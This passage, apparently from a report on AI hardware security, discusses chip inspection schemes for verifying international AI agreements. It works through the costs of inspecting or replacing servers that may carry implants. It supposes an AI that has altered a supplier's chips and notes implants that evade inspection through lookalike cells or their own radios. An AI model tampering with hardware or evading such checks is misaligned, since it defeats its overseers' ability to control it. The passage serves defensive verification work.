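Planners can also control their pessimism more easily if they write down their assumptions. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make four specific pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They then look for ways to check compliance with AI agreements even if those assumptions hold. A planner could treat hardware similarly, for instance by assuming that the AI had altered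 one supplier's chips but not every supplier's, and asking which precautions would still help.

### Paying for better evidence

An owner who can't decide between 2% and 20% might do better to inspect some of the hardware. Baker and colleagues propose a way to do this on a large scale, so that rival states could check each other's AI data centres even if the chip designer, the manufacturer and the data centre's owner were all helping to hide a violation.

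The designer would first disclose the chip's design. Inspectors would pick finished chips at random, strip away the layers one by one and scan each with an electron microscope. They would check that the scans match the disclosed layout, and that the layout contains the intended circuit and no analogue additions, such as the charge-storing trigger in A2. Experts would also search the design for backdoors, since a chip can match a malicious design. Inspectors might also have to scan the memory that holds the first startup code, because malicious firmware can falsely report that it is genuine.

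Scanning a modern chip with up to 100 layers could take too long to be useful. Baker and colleagues would speed it up by working in parallel, in three ways:

- dismantle many copies of the chip, each down to a different layer, and scan them all at once
- scan several samples of the same layer at the same time
- use many electron beams, or slices of the chip, within each layer

Inspectors could also scan only the most important parts, such as the module that holds the security keys. All of this requires more equipment and destroys more chips. Baker and colleagues call the approach technically ambitious and list matching a scanned chip to its design as an unsolved research problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly proposes that international inspectors examine the designs and a few randomly chosen chips, with repeated tests during the design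 process.

An inspection is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Return to the 10,000 servers, and suppose there is an illustrative 4% chance that they contain an implant that would cause the $5 billion loss after a firmware rewrite. That is above the 2% threshold, so without more evidence the owner should replace them, at an extra cost of $98 million. Now suppose an inspection costs $5 million, would expose such an implant 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of an implant falls to

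(0.04 × 0.2) ÷ (0.04 × 0.2 + 0.96) ≈ 0.8%

The owner can then keep the servers. This plan costs about $48 million on average, roughly half as much as replacing everything at once. That figure includes the inspection, the occasional replacement and the implants the inspection would miss.

If a weaker inspection exposed an implant only half the time, a clean result would lower the chance that the servers contain one from 4% to about 2.04%, still slightly above the 1.96% threshold for replacing them. The owner would replace the servers whatever the inspectors found, so the $5 million would be wasted.

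The detection rate depends on the attack as well as the equipment. If only some of the servers contain an implant, it also depends on how many servers the inspectors sample. The rate could be close to zero for chips altered with Dorschel's lookalike cells, even if inspectors dismantled every chip, because the images would look the same. Baker and colleagues also describe devices that sit outside the AI chips and work without anyone having to trust the chips, such as network taps that record the data passing between them. An owner worried about lookalike cells might get more from a tap made by a different supplier, which could catch an implant's messages even if nobody found the implant. The tap would have to be on a connection the implant uses, and it would miss messages sent over an implant's own radio.
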